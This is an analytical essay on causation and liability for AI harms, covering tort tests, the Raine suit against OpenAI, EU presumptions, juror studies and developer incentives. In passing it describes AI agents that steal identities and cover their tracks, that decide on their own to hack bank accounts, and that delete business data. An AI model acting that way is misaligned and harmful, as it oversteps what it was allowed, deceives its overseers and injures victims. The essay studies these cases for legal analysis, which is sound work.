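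Courts make an exception for cases like this, which involve what lawyers call multiple sufficient causes. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a locomotive merged with another fire before reaching the claimant's land. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material element in the damage. The Restatement (Third) of Torts now treats each act as a cause if it alone would have caused the same harm at the same time.

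The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more general test in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS) of conditions that actually existed. For example, the first fire, the dry timber and the lack of rain were together enough to destroy the house. The dry timber and the lack of rain were not enough on their own, so the first fire was a cause. The second fire also passes the test, because it was necessary to a similar set that contains it in place of the first fire.

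The NESS test also works when no single contribution would have been enough. Suppose seven factories each release one unit of poison into a river, and five units kill the fish. Without any one factory there would still have been six units, so none of them is a but-for cause. But each factory, together with any four others, makes a set of five that would have been too small without it. More generally, if the factories release a total of *Q*, the fish die at *T*, and one factory releases *q*, that factory is a but-for cause only if

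*Q* − *q* < *T* ≤ *Q*

It passes the NESS test if some group of the other factories released an amount *S* such that

*S* < *T* ≤ *S* + *q*

An attacker could create the same situation by combining help from several AI models. The attack might have succeeded without any particular one of them, but each model's help could still have been a necessary part of a combination that was enough to carry it out.

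California juries use a vaguer test and decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Under the standard instruction, the factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. An optional sentence restores the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if "the same harm would have occurred without that conduct". Judges should omit that sentence when each of two independent causes was enough alone to cause the harm.

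OpenAI will probably want the jury in *Raine* to hear that sentence. Adam's parents could ask the judge to omit it by comparing his illness to the second fire, but they would then be arguing that the illness alone was enough to kill him when he died. They would do better to argue that it was not enough. ChatGPT would then be a but-for cause of his death, and they would not need the exception.

If one fire destroys the house and the other arrives ten minutes later, only the first caused the destruction. The second may still affect how much the owner receives, because a house in the path of an unstoppable fire is worth very little. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an electric wire to save himself and was electrocuted. New Hampshire's highest court held that if he would otherwise have fallen to his death, the electricity company owed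 almost nothing for his lost future. If he would have survived with serious injuries, the damages should reflect the life he would have had with those injuries.

OpenAI could use *Dillon* to argue for lower damages even if ChatGPT caused Adam's death. But the boy in *Dillon* was already falling from a bridge, and nobody could have caught him. A suicidal teenager can recover and live for another 70 years, so a court should want strong evidence before it lowers damages on the assumption that Adam would have died anyway.

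### "Another model would have given the same answer"

Suppose a chatbot helps a man attack a company's computers, and the company sues the chatbot's developer. The developer replies that if its chatbot had refused, the man would have got the same answer from a rival's chatbot. This differs from the case of the two fires, where both fires actually burned, because the rival's chatbot never gave the answer.

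The but-for and NESS tests give different results here. The NESS test counts only conditions that actually existed, so the rival's unused model is irrelevant. The developer's answer was a cause if the attack depended on it. Under the but-for test, the court asks what the man would have done if he had been refused. If he would have gone to the rival and succeeded, the developer did not cause the attack.

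If every developer can use this defence, the victim's claim gets weaker as the danger grows. Suppose each careless model independently answers half of such requests, and the man will try each available model once. The first one he asks helps him.

| Careless models available | Chance, before he starts, that at least one will help | Chance that a refusal by the first would have stopped him |
|---|---|---|
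| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.2% |

If even one other carelessly built model is available, the victim cannot show that a refusal would probably have prevented the attack. If there are ten such models, the man is almost certain to find help, and each developer can truthfully say that its model's refusal would almost certainly have made no difference. But he would have found no help if all ten had been built carefully enough to refuse.

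When deciding whether a defendant was careless, American courts have long rejected the excuse that others in its industry acted the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing the weather forecast because they had no working radios. Few other tugs had working radios either, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. It would be odd if an AI developer could not use its rivals' carelessness to excuse its own, but could still escape liability by arguing at the causation stage that those rivals would have caused the same harm.

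The case against liability is strong when the developer added nothing. Ramakrishnan imagines a lawyer who truthfully tells a chatbot that he is researching AI liability and asks how a model might respond to a depressed person. The conversation includes information that he later uses to kill himself. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable, even if the chatbot's answer was a but-for cause of the death. The claim would be weaker still if the lawyer could have found the same information in any library. Liability for such answers would encourage refusals without making anyone safer.

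*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that people should judge open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, by their marginal risk. This is the danger the models add beyond what existing technology, such as web search, already makes possible.

One way to respect both concerns is to count innocent alternatives but not careless ones. A developer could then defend itself by pointing to a library book, or to a rival's model that would have given the same answer despite reasonable care, but not to the model of an equally careless rival. *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), another case about merging fires, offers some precedent. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable because the other fire probably had a human origin, but suggested that the result would have been different if that fire had been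 natural. The newer Restatement would hold the railway liable either way.

Open-weight models make this compromise harder to sustain. Once people have copies of a model, its developer cannot take them back, and users can often remove its safeguards. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a broader set of tests and put the gap at about three months that December. A company whose model helped with an attack might soon be able to show that a free open-weight model would have helped just as much.

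These figures describe average performance, so a court would still need evidence about the particular request. Timing would also matter, because in the first months after releasing a leading model, a developer cannot plausibly say that an open model would have done the same. Months later that claim may be true, but defenders can use the delay. Ramakrishnan describes how developers sometimes give a new model first to the people who run critical infrastructure, so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get access. If the victim would have repaired the weakness during those months, a later attack using an open model would have failed, so the harm from the earlier attack was not bound to happen anyway.

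### How legislators have drawn the line

The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 excludes information that a model provides if the public can already get it in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook as an alternative source, but not a rival's chatbot, even one that is free to download. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, excluded information available from any source other than the very large models it regulated, so a developer could perhaps have cited a smaller open-weight model.

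Neither wording makes clear what counts as similar. The facts in an answer may all be public but scattered across a hundred technical papers that a beginner could not understand. A model that gathers and explains those facts and corrects a beginner's mistakes gives him help he could not have found in a library. An exclusion based only on whether each fact was public would not account for most of what a good tutor adds.

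SB 53 also uses the standard of whether a model would "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. This is looser than the but-for test, since a model can contribute a great deal to an attack that might have happened anyway. But meeting the standard doesn't show who was at fault. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model makes sending email much more efficient, and a criminal uses it to spread malicious software to many more computers. If he reaches 10,000 instead of 1,000, the model contributed materially to the attack, and 9,000 of the victims would have been safe without it. Yet few people would blame a developer for making email easier to send.

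The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed had a separate rule for harm that a person inflicted with a model's help. The harm counted as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. This test is more demanding than SB 53's wording, but it would not automatically excuse a developer just because a rival was equally careless.

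Because injured people cannot sue under either act, the wording matters to them mainly as a model for courts and later laws. AB 316, a California law that does apply to lawsuits, stops defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm would have happened anyway.

In September 2026, several U.S. senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when people misuse them. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they wanted to give companies more reason to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. If an agent attacks on its own, its developer cannot argue that the attacker would have used another model, because no person was choosing a model for the attack. The developer could still argue that a criminal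 would soon have exploited the same weakness. For attacks by people, a federal law would have to specify, as SB 53 does, whether a rival's model counts as an alternative.

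## Proving what would have happened, and who bears the doubt

Suppose a developer releases a medical chatbot without running a safety test it had planned, and the chatbot tells a man to take a dangerous dose of his heart medicine. He follows the advice and ends up in intensive care. His lawyers can show that the answer led to the injury, and perhaps that skipping the test was careless. They must also prove that he would not have been injured if the developer had run the test.

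Tortious-aspect causation requires the man to prove what would have happened to him if the same developer had run the test and then released a chatbot. The court cannot simply imagine a world without the chatbot, because the developer's fault was skipping the test.

### The test that nobody ran

The test would have protected him only if it had revealed the problem, the developer had responded, and the response had prevented this particular answer. Suppose the test would have had an 80% chance of revealing the problem, the developer would then have had a 75% chance of acting, and that action would have had an 80% chance of preventing the answer. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 48%. Each step is more likely than not, but the claim narrowly fails because an American claimant has to show a probability above 50%, as Lawfare explains.

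OpenAI could use this kind of argument in *Raine* and related suits. According to Ramakrishnan, the plaintiffs allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch a day before Google. Even if they prove this, OpenAI can reply that longer testing would have changed nothing.

Weil expects many claims to fail at this point. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that AI models are so opaque that nobody can trace a path from the missing test to the harmful answer. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that steals identities to make money for its user and covers its tracks. The victims would have to prove that some specific precaution would have stopped it, "which may not be possible". Under strict liability, they would only have to connect their losses to the agent. That should often be easier. *Tort Law Can Play an Important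 Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's proposal, predicts that many AI harms will be traceable to a specific system.

Opacity hinders some of these steps less than others. If the developer still has the model, an expert can run the missing test years later. The expert can also replay the man's question many times with and without a proposed safeguard, which compares the two designs without requiring anyone to understand the model's inner workings. Replaying a long conversation is less informative, because the user would have replied differently to different answers.

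To decide whether the developer would have acted on a bad result, a court can look at its emails, release policy and response to earlier warnings. The developer might argue that it would have released the chatbot anyway. An English hospital made a similar argument in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), after a doctor failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing problems. The doctor said that even if she had come, she would not have put a tube into his airway. The House of Lords held that this would be no defence if not inserting the tube would also have been careless. The family lost only because respectable medical opinion supported not inserting it. By the same reasoning, a developer should not escape liability by showing that it would have carelessly ignored the test.

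Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin raised a related worry in 2019, arguing that disputes over fault in self-driving car accidents would turn into costly arguments about obscure engineering failures. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can look at a manufacturer's policies, release decisions and accident rates without understanding its software, just as they don't need to understand a driver's brain. Abraham has since become more optimistic about ordinary tort law. In *Untangling AI Liability*, he and Sharkey argue that conventional principles can resolve many of the difficulties AI seems to create.

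### How American courts make causation easier to prove

Ramakrishnan also thinks Weil overlooks how often courts relax the rules on proof. When a manufacturer leaves out a warning, for example, the injured person can rarely prove that she would have read and obeyed it. Many courts therefore apply a heeding presumption, assuming that she would have followed the warning unless there is evidence that she would not. A bad test result is a kind of warning to the developer, so a court could similarly assume that the developer would have acted on it. But not every state accepts the presumption. A California appeals court declined to adopt it in *Huitt v. Southern California Gas* (2010), and many of the suits against OpenAI are in California.

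Judge Guido Calabresi (1998), in *Zuchowicz v. United States*, went further in a case about a drug overdose. A naval hospital prescribed Patricia Zuchowicz 1,600 milligrams of Danocrine a day, twice the recommended maximum, and she took that dose for a month. Later that year, doctors diagnosed a rare and fatal lung disease, and she died in 1991. The government admitted that the prescription was careless but denied that it had caused her illness. So few people had taken such a high dose that nobody had statistics on its effects.

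An expert ruled out the other known drug-related causes, so Danocrine had probably caused the disease. But Calabresi pointed out that the correct dose might have caused it too, so her husband also had to show that she would not have become ill on that dose. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, the court adopted a generous rule for such cases. If an act is careless because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a judge or jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. The court upheld an award of just over $1 million.

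The man who took too much heart medicine could rely on this rule. Skipping the test was careless because it raised the chance of releasing a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice, and the chatbot gave him such advice.

Abraham (2013) calls *Zuchowicz* the most provocative example of "self-proving causation", in which proof of carelessness also helps to prove causation. The rule applies regardless of how much the carelessness raised the risk. If the test would have caught only one dangerous answer in ten, the man would probably have received the same advice anyway, but a jury could still find for him. Both of the husband's experts testified that the overdose was responsible, so the case is a less radical precedent than it first appears.

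Courts can be lenient about proof of causation even without a formal rule. According to a section of the Restatement that Ramakrishnan quotes, many courts accept weaker proof when the defendant's wrongdoing is clear, especially if the claimant has gathered all the evidence she reasonably could. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain chose not to go back for a missing crew member last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages. Juries also tend to decide carelessness and causation together in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weak evidence of causation.

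Ramakrishnan is right that opacity need not defeat these claims. But courts' leniency is unpredictable, and a claimant who has found one ordinary mistake may receive less of it than one who has damning emails.

Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. The man would no longer need to show that the test mattered, but other claimants would still need to show that the system did. If a suicidal teenager had been ill for years, or a hacker could have used other tools, the evidence on that point may be unclear under either rule. Ramakrishnan suspects that under strict liability, judges would still quietly consider the developer's carelessness when deciding whether to let such a case reach a jury. He also suggests, more tentatively, that they might dismiss more cases for lack of causation.

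### When a risk rises from 3 to 5 in 100,000

Sometimes researchers know how much a product raises a risk, but nobody can tell which victims it injured. Suppose 3 in 100,000 people in some group seriously harm themselves each year, while 5 in 100,000 do so among otherwise similar people who use a badly designed companion chatbot.

If a million people use the chatbot, 50 of them harm themselves. If it prevents no cases, 30 of the 50 would have done so anyway, and the other 20 would not. With *R*₀ as the risk without the chatbot and *R*₁ as the risk with it, the share of cases due to the chatbot is

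(*R*₁ − *R*₀) / *R*₁

which is 2/5, or 40%.

If nothing distinguishes the 50 claimants, each has a 40% chance of being one of the 20 whom the chatbot injured. Under the more-likely-than-not rule, all 50 lose, including those 20. Proportional liability would instead give each claimant 40% of their losses. If each injury costs $1 million, the company would pay 50 people $400,000 each, or $20 million in total, which equals the harm it caused.

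| Risk with the chatbot, per 100,000 | Cases among a million users | Cases due to the chatbot | Company pays under the more-likely-than-not rule | Company pays under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 20 (40%) | $0 | $20 million |
| 6 | 60 | 30 (50%) | $0 | $30 million |
| 7 | 70 | 40 (57%) | $70 million | $40 million |
| 9 | 90 | 60 (67%) | $90 million | $60 million |

Under the more-likely-than-not rule, nobody recovers anything unless the chatbot more than doubles the risk, in which case every injured person recovers in full. Under proportional liability, the company pays the correct total, but each person receives the wrong amount. The 20 people the chatbot injured receive less than half of their losses, and the other 30 receive money for injuries it did not cause.

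Courts have mostly considered proportional awards in medical cases, where they can treat a lost chance of recovery as an injury. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late cancer diagnosis had cut a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%, and Washington's Supreme Court let the claim proceed. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake had cut the patient's chance from 42% to 25%, but the House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two. If an AI tool missed a similar cancer, the patient's right to claim for the lost chance could depend on the jurisdiction.

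The 40% figure depends on the assumption that the chatbot prevents no cases. Suppose instead that it talks ten of the original 30 people out of harming themselves but leads 30 others to do so. There are still 50 cases, but the chatbot caused 30 of them, or 60%. Each claimant now wins in full under the more-likely-than-not rule. The overall rates are the same in both examples, so they show only that the chatbot caused at least 40% of the cases. A company that argues its chatbot has saved many users also implies that, for any given overall rate, the chatbot caused more of the remaining cases.

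For a negligence claim, 40% is too high if a carefully designed chatbot would also have raised the risk. Suppose a careful design would have led to 4 cases in 100,000. Under strict liability, a court would compare the 5 cases that occurred with the 3 expected without the chatbot, and attribute 40% of the cases to the chatbot. In negligence, it would compare the 5 with the 4 expected from a careful design, so it would attribute only 20% to the company's carelessness.

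Researchers would struggle to measure such small differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3 to 5 in 100,000, at the usual level of statistical significance, they would need about 1.6 million users and as many similar non-users. They would also have to allow for the possibility that lonely or depressed people are more likely to use companion chatbots. Few organisations other than the developers have enough data to attempt this.

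Evidence about an individual claimant can give a more accurate probability than the group figures. A transcript in which a chatbot repeatedly urged a previously healthy woman to hurt herself would raise her probability well above 40%, while one that showed only a recipe request would bring it close to zero.

### Europe's presumptions

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) judges a product by the safety people are entitled to expect. It leaves the burden of proof on the injured person but makes it lighter. The reason given, as quoted in the National Law Review, is that manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person".

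Under Article 9 of the European Union directive, a claimant who has shown that her claim is plausible can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose the evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a claimant who might otherwise receive thousands of pages of computer logs.

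Article 10 then tells courts when to presume a defect or a causal link.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances caused the damage | The product was defective |
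| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link, or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose the man with the heart medicine shows that the chatbot was defective because it recommended dangerous doses. An overdose is typical of that defect, so the court presumes that the defect caused his injury. The manufacturer might rebut this by proving that his doctor had already told him to take the same dose. The man does not have to prove that the skipped test would have changed anything, because his claim concerns the product rather than the developer's conduct.

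The presumption for excessively difficult cases addresses Weil's concern about opacity. The European Union's recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology and say that a claimant need not explain how an AI system's particular features make causation harder to prove.

The claimant still has to show that a defect or causal link is "likely", and how much the presumption helps may depend on the country. German judges normally have to be close to certain of a fact, so a presumption based on likelihood could make a large difference there. Irish courts already decide civil cases on what is more likely than not, so the presumption may add little. If "likely" means more than 50%, the presumption would not help a claimant who could show only a 40% probability.

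Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes two earlier rulings by the EU's highest court that pointed in this direction. In 2015, the court held that pacemakers could count as defective if their product group had an abnormally high failure rate, without proof that a particular patient's pacemaker was faulty. In 2017, it allowed national courts to infer that a vaccine had caused an illness from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without a scientific consensus.

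The European Commission had planned a second law for claims based on carelessness, such as a claim against a hospital that misused an AI system. It proposed this law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. A draft from the Council of the European Union describes the directive as covering "the disclosure of information and the burden of proof" in fault-based claims. The Commission reasoned that victims could find it very hard to connect someone's fault to what an AI system did, because these systems are opaque.

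The proposal would have helped the man in the skipped-test example with the missing step in his proof. He would have had to show that the defendant had breached a legal duty intended to prevent this kind of damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output, and that the output had led to his injury. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output, unless the defendant proved otherwise. If the law had required the test, he would no longer have needed to prove what the developer would have done with the result.

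The presumption would not have applied to a high-risk system if the claimant could reasonably obtain the evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, it would have applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to AI Standard of Care's *EU AI Act Liability*. Claims based on carelessness therefore depend on each country's rules of proof. The withdrawal matters most to those the product directive does not protect, such as a company whose computers an AI agent has disabled or someone who has lost only money, because they cannot use Article 10.

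### How people assign blame when AI is involved

American juries often have to decide what would have happened from incomplete evidence, and their intuitions may not follow the legal tests. Carro and Lagnado studied these intuitions in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), using five online experiments with British and American participants. In each experiment, a person and an AI system played a part in the hacking of bank accounts, and participants rated each party's role on scales from 0 to 100.

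In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user had asked the AI to make money quickly, without suggesting a crime, and that the AI had decided by itself to hack the accounts. They gave the AI an average score of 80 for causing the losses and the user 42, a fairly large difference (standardised effect 0.78). They also thought the losses would have been less likely without the AI than without the user, so their judgments broadly agreed with the but-for test.

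In the second experiment, one group read about a user who had explicitly ordered the hack. Participants in this group now rated the user as more of a cause than the AI, by 82 to 62, and much more to blame, by 87 to 47. But they gave almost the same answer to the but-for question for both, rating the likelihood of the losses at 24 without the user and 22 without the AI. They probably rated the user as more of a cause because they also considered who had chosen to do wrong. In a third experiment, the AI gave the order and a person carried it out, and participants rated the person as the main cause.

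The fourth experiment, with 159 people in the final sample, added a developer. One group read that the developer had tested the AI, discovered that it could attack banks, and released it anyway. The other read that the developer had skipped the tests. Carro and Lagnado found no significant difference in how much participants blamed the developer or considered it a cause. This suggests that a company may gain little sympathy by skipping tests that could reveal a danger. However, the user had ordered the hack only in the version where the developer ignored its test results, so the two groups differed in more than testing. Participants also read that the skipped tests could have predicted the failure, which a real claimant would have to prove.

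Jurors who blame an AI system have to reassign that blame, because the system cannot pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases, such as a voice-cloning scam and an AI system that deleted business data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (the company that put it into service). Of the 190 people who passed an attention check in both cases, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told participants that an AI system could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

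When the AI was removed, the victim or the user took on some of its share of fault in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed it (73%). Part of this increase was arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for that, the victim or user still gained fault in 27% of the answers. One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the deployer's fell to 30%. If the victim had lost $100,000, this change would have cut compensation from $90,000 to $75,000 under the usual rule that deducts the victim's share.

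Some participants may have had good reasons for not shifting the blame to the deployer, because Nguyen and colleagues deliberately gave the deployer no causal role in two of the four cases. But only about a quarter of the answers that blamed the AI came from those cases. A more important limitation is that participants read short descriptions on their own, while real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another.

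The experiment also tested whether people change their findings when they learn the financial consequences. Some states, for example, deny compensation to a victim who bears at least half of the fault. Telling participants about such a threshold raised the proportion of findings on the side that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but none of the four rules had a statistically significant effect individually. One person raised the deployer's share of the fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the level at which the deployer could have to pay the user's share as well.

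In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied crashes in which a self-driving car was not at fault. They found that people held the car's maker more liable than they held a human driver in the same position or the maker of a human-driven car. The self-driving car drew people's attention, and they more readily imagined how it might have avoided the crash. A jury could therefore compare the car with an ideal driver even if the law required a comparison with a careful one.

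Studies disagree on whether people blame self-driving cars more than human drivers. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both made mistakes. In 2021, Matija Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation they tested. Jurors' reactions probably depend on the details of the crash, so a judge who wants them to use a particular baseline should describe it clearly.

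### Why a developer may prefer not to know

If the developer had run the missing test and found the dangerous advice, the result would have been the man's best evidence. It would have shown that testing could reveal the problem and that the developer knew about it, which could lead to punitive damages. Without that result, the man has to prove both points indirectly.

Ramakrishnan argues that liability therefore discourages companies from investigating their own products. A careful testing record can help a company defend itself, but claimants' lawyers can also use it against the company. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer products have the same incentive not to investigate, but regulators can require them to test or to report dangers. He argues that AI developers face no comparable regulator in America, and he wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that they investigate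 the risks.

Strict liability would not remove a company's temptation to avoid creating evidence that could be used against it. A claimant could win without proving carelessness, but she would still want evidence of it because it could increase her award. The company would have even more reason to avoid creating proof of causation, because a claimant who had that proof could recover damages more easily.

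The same problem affects how a developer releases a model. If a hacker uses a model through the developer's servers, the developer's logs may show his prompts and the model's outputs. If he downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own computer, the developer has no such logs, and his victims may never learn which model he used. Ramakrishnan points out that the requirement to prove causation can therefore reward the riskier kind of release. Unlike strict liability, negligence law partly offsets this, because a court can find that the open release was itself careless.

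In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer or other conditions because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy, but they could not tell which of many companies had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market share. This was sensible because the pills were essentially the same. AI models differ greatly in their abilities and safeguards, so a model's market share is weak evidence of whether it helped a particular hacker.

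Logs can also help the developer. OpenAI's defence in *Raine* relies partly on messages in which ChatGPT referred Adam to sources of help. Developers also have good reasons to delete conversations, since many contain medical or family secrets. A developer could reduce this conflict between privacy and evidence by keeping each released version of the model and its instructions, so that experts could rerun tests without the developer having to store everyone's conversations. Users can often supply their own transcripts, but a stranger whom a user attacks usually cannot supply that user's.

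American courts can punish a company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but this does little when the company never created the evidence. The European Union directive has a similar gap, because its disclosure rule, Article 9, covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The directive's recitals partly fill this gap with a presumption, under which a court should treat a product as defective if the manufacturer left out a logging function that the law requires.

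American courts could adapt the rule from *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Ramakrishnan cites. A father and his young son drowned in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the sign the law required in place of one. Nobody saw what happened. California's Supreme Court made the hotel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness.

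Suppose a developer carelessly leaves out software that would have monitored conversations for signs of self-harm, and a user is badly injured. The software might have prevented the injury, and it would have left a record of the danger. On the reasoning in *Haft*, the developer should have to prove that the software would have made no difference. Developers could still delete conversations they had no good reason to monitor, but they would not benefit from lacking records that a careful company would have had.

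## What each baseline leads developers to build and release

A developer's decisions about what to build and release depend partly on how much it expects courts to make it pay for injuries. The baseline can therefore affect how many people its systems injure, as well as who pays for those injuries.

Suppose human drivers cause 100 injuries over a certain number of miles. A developer could cover the same miles with system A, which would cause 40 injuries, or with system B, which would cause 25 but cost $9 million more. Before paying for injuries or for B's extra safety, the developer would earn $30 million with either system. Each injury costs $1 million and happens to a stranger, such as a pedestrian. The developer cares only about profit, and the human drivers pay nothing for the injuries they cause.

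### Neither system, the cheaper one or the safer one

If the developer has to pay for every injury its system causes, it loses $10 million with A ($30 million minus $40 million). It loses $4 million with B, because it earns $30 million, spends $9 million on safety and pays $25 million for injuries. It therefore releases neither system, and human drivers go on injuring 100 people.

If courts compare the system's injury rate with the human rate, both systems pass easily and the developer pays nothing. It earns $30 million with A and $21 million with B, so it releases A. The pooled rate that Diamantis proposes would have the same effect as long as humans did most of the driving.

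If courts compare A with a safer design, they will find that B would have prevented $15 million of injuries for $9 million more. A developer that released A would keep $15 million after paying for the 15 extra injuries. If it releases B, it owes no damages and keeps $21 million, so it releases B.

To see which result is best for society, we can add the developer's earnings before compensation to the value of the injuries prevented. Compensation doesn't affect the total because it only moves money from one person to another. A is worth $30 million plus $60 million, or $90 million. B is worth $21 million plus $75 million, or $96 million.

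| What the developer pays for | Profit with A | Profit with B | Developer releases | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every injury | −$10 million | −$4 million | Neither | $0 |
| Nothing, if it beats the human rate | $30 million | $21 million | A | $90 million |
| Injuries that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented | $15 million | $21 million | B | $96 million |

The result is harder to predict if courts ask what a careful human driver would have done in each crash. Suppose such a driver would have avoided 16 of A's injuries and four of B's. The developer earns $14 million with A and $17 million with B, so it releases B. But B might be safer mainly because it sees people in the dark whom no human could have seen. If a careful driver would have avoided only six of A's injuries and four of B's, the developer earns $24 million with A and releases it instead. This baseline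 encourages developers to fix mistakes that a careful human would not make, but gives them little reason to do better than a careful human could.

If courts ask what safety people were entitled to expect, the developer's choice depends on the level the courts set. A standard of 30 injuries over these miles would lead the developer to release B, while a standard of 50 would let it release A.

### Care and activity

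Economists have a standard explanation for why full liability fails here, which Wagner's *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?* traces to a 1980 paper by the economist Steven Shavell. Shavell showed that negligence and strict liability can both lead people to take the right amount of care, but only strict liability also influences how much of the activity they do.

In the example, full liability gets the care level right because the developer would do $6 million better with B than with A, which is exactly how much better B is for society. But it gets the activity level wrong, because the developer pays for the injuries its system causes and receives nothing for the 100 that human drivers no longer cause. Ben-Shahar (2000), in *Causation and Foreseeability*, uses Shavell's word "crushing" for liability that deters a worthwhile activity by charging it for losses that would have happened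 anyway. For example, a carmaker that has to pay for accidents caused by bad roads, which no change to its cars could prevent, won't make its cars safer but may make fewer of them.

The people B hits might have got home safely with humans on the road, so it may seem odd to say that B's 25 injuries would have happened regardless. Ben-Shahar's distinction between backward-looking and forward-looking causation helps explain this. In hindsight, B is a but-for cause of the injury in a given crash, but viewed from the day of release, it reduces the expected number of injuries from 100 to 25. A court hears from the 25 people B injured, but the developer's decision also spares a much larger number, and nobody knows who they are.

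Comparing designs can err in the other direction and lead to too much activity. Suppose the developer could also use B to carry people who now take the train. This would earn another $10 million and cause 12 injuries, none of which would have happened on the train. No better design exists, so the developer owes nothing and offers the service, at a net loss to society of $2 million. Under full liability, it would not offer the service. This is a version of the problem Weil identifies in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, which is that a developer that takes every precaution worth its cost still leaves other people to bear the remaining danger.

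### If human drivers already paid

The case against full liability depends heavily on assuming that human drivers pay nothing for the injuries they cause. If they had to pay for all 100 injuries, customers would pay the developer up to $100 million more for a system that relieved them of that liability. The developer would then earn up to $130 million before its own costs. Under full liability, it would keep $90 million with A and $96 million with B, so it would release B. Its profits would equal the gains to society because its customers would pay it for the injuries prevented.

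Real drivers pay for some of the harm they cause, mostly through insurance. Under full liability, the developer needs only a little over $4 million more from its customers to make B profitable. If it could charge customers everything they saved, it could raise that much as long as drivers were paying for just over 4% of the harm they cause. So the objection that full liability would keep safer cars off the road is fairly weak, at least with numbers like these.

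It is stronger for a medical chatbot, which has large externalised benefits. Most of the illness the chatbot helps prevent is nobody's legal fault, so no existing liability disappears when people start using it.

Shavell later found a different problem with strict liability, which arises once every car drives itself. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019), two cars collide and each passenger suffers a $25,000 loss, so the crash costs society $50,000. With no liability, each passenger bears his own $25,000 loss. With strict liability, each manufacturer pays the passenger in the other car and recovers the money from its own customers through a charge per mile. Each passenger is then fully compensated for his injury but pays, on average, $25,000 per crash in charges, so his total cost is the same as with no liability.

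Suppose better software in one of the cars would prevent such a crash but cost that car's passenger $40,000. He wouldn't buy it, because it would save him only $25,000, even though it would save society $50,000. Shavell's solution is to make manufacturers pay the damages to the state instead of the victim. Each passenger would then bear his own $25,000 loss and pay another $25,000 in charges, so he would want the software and would also have a reason to travel less.

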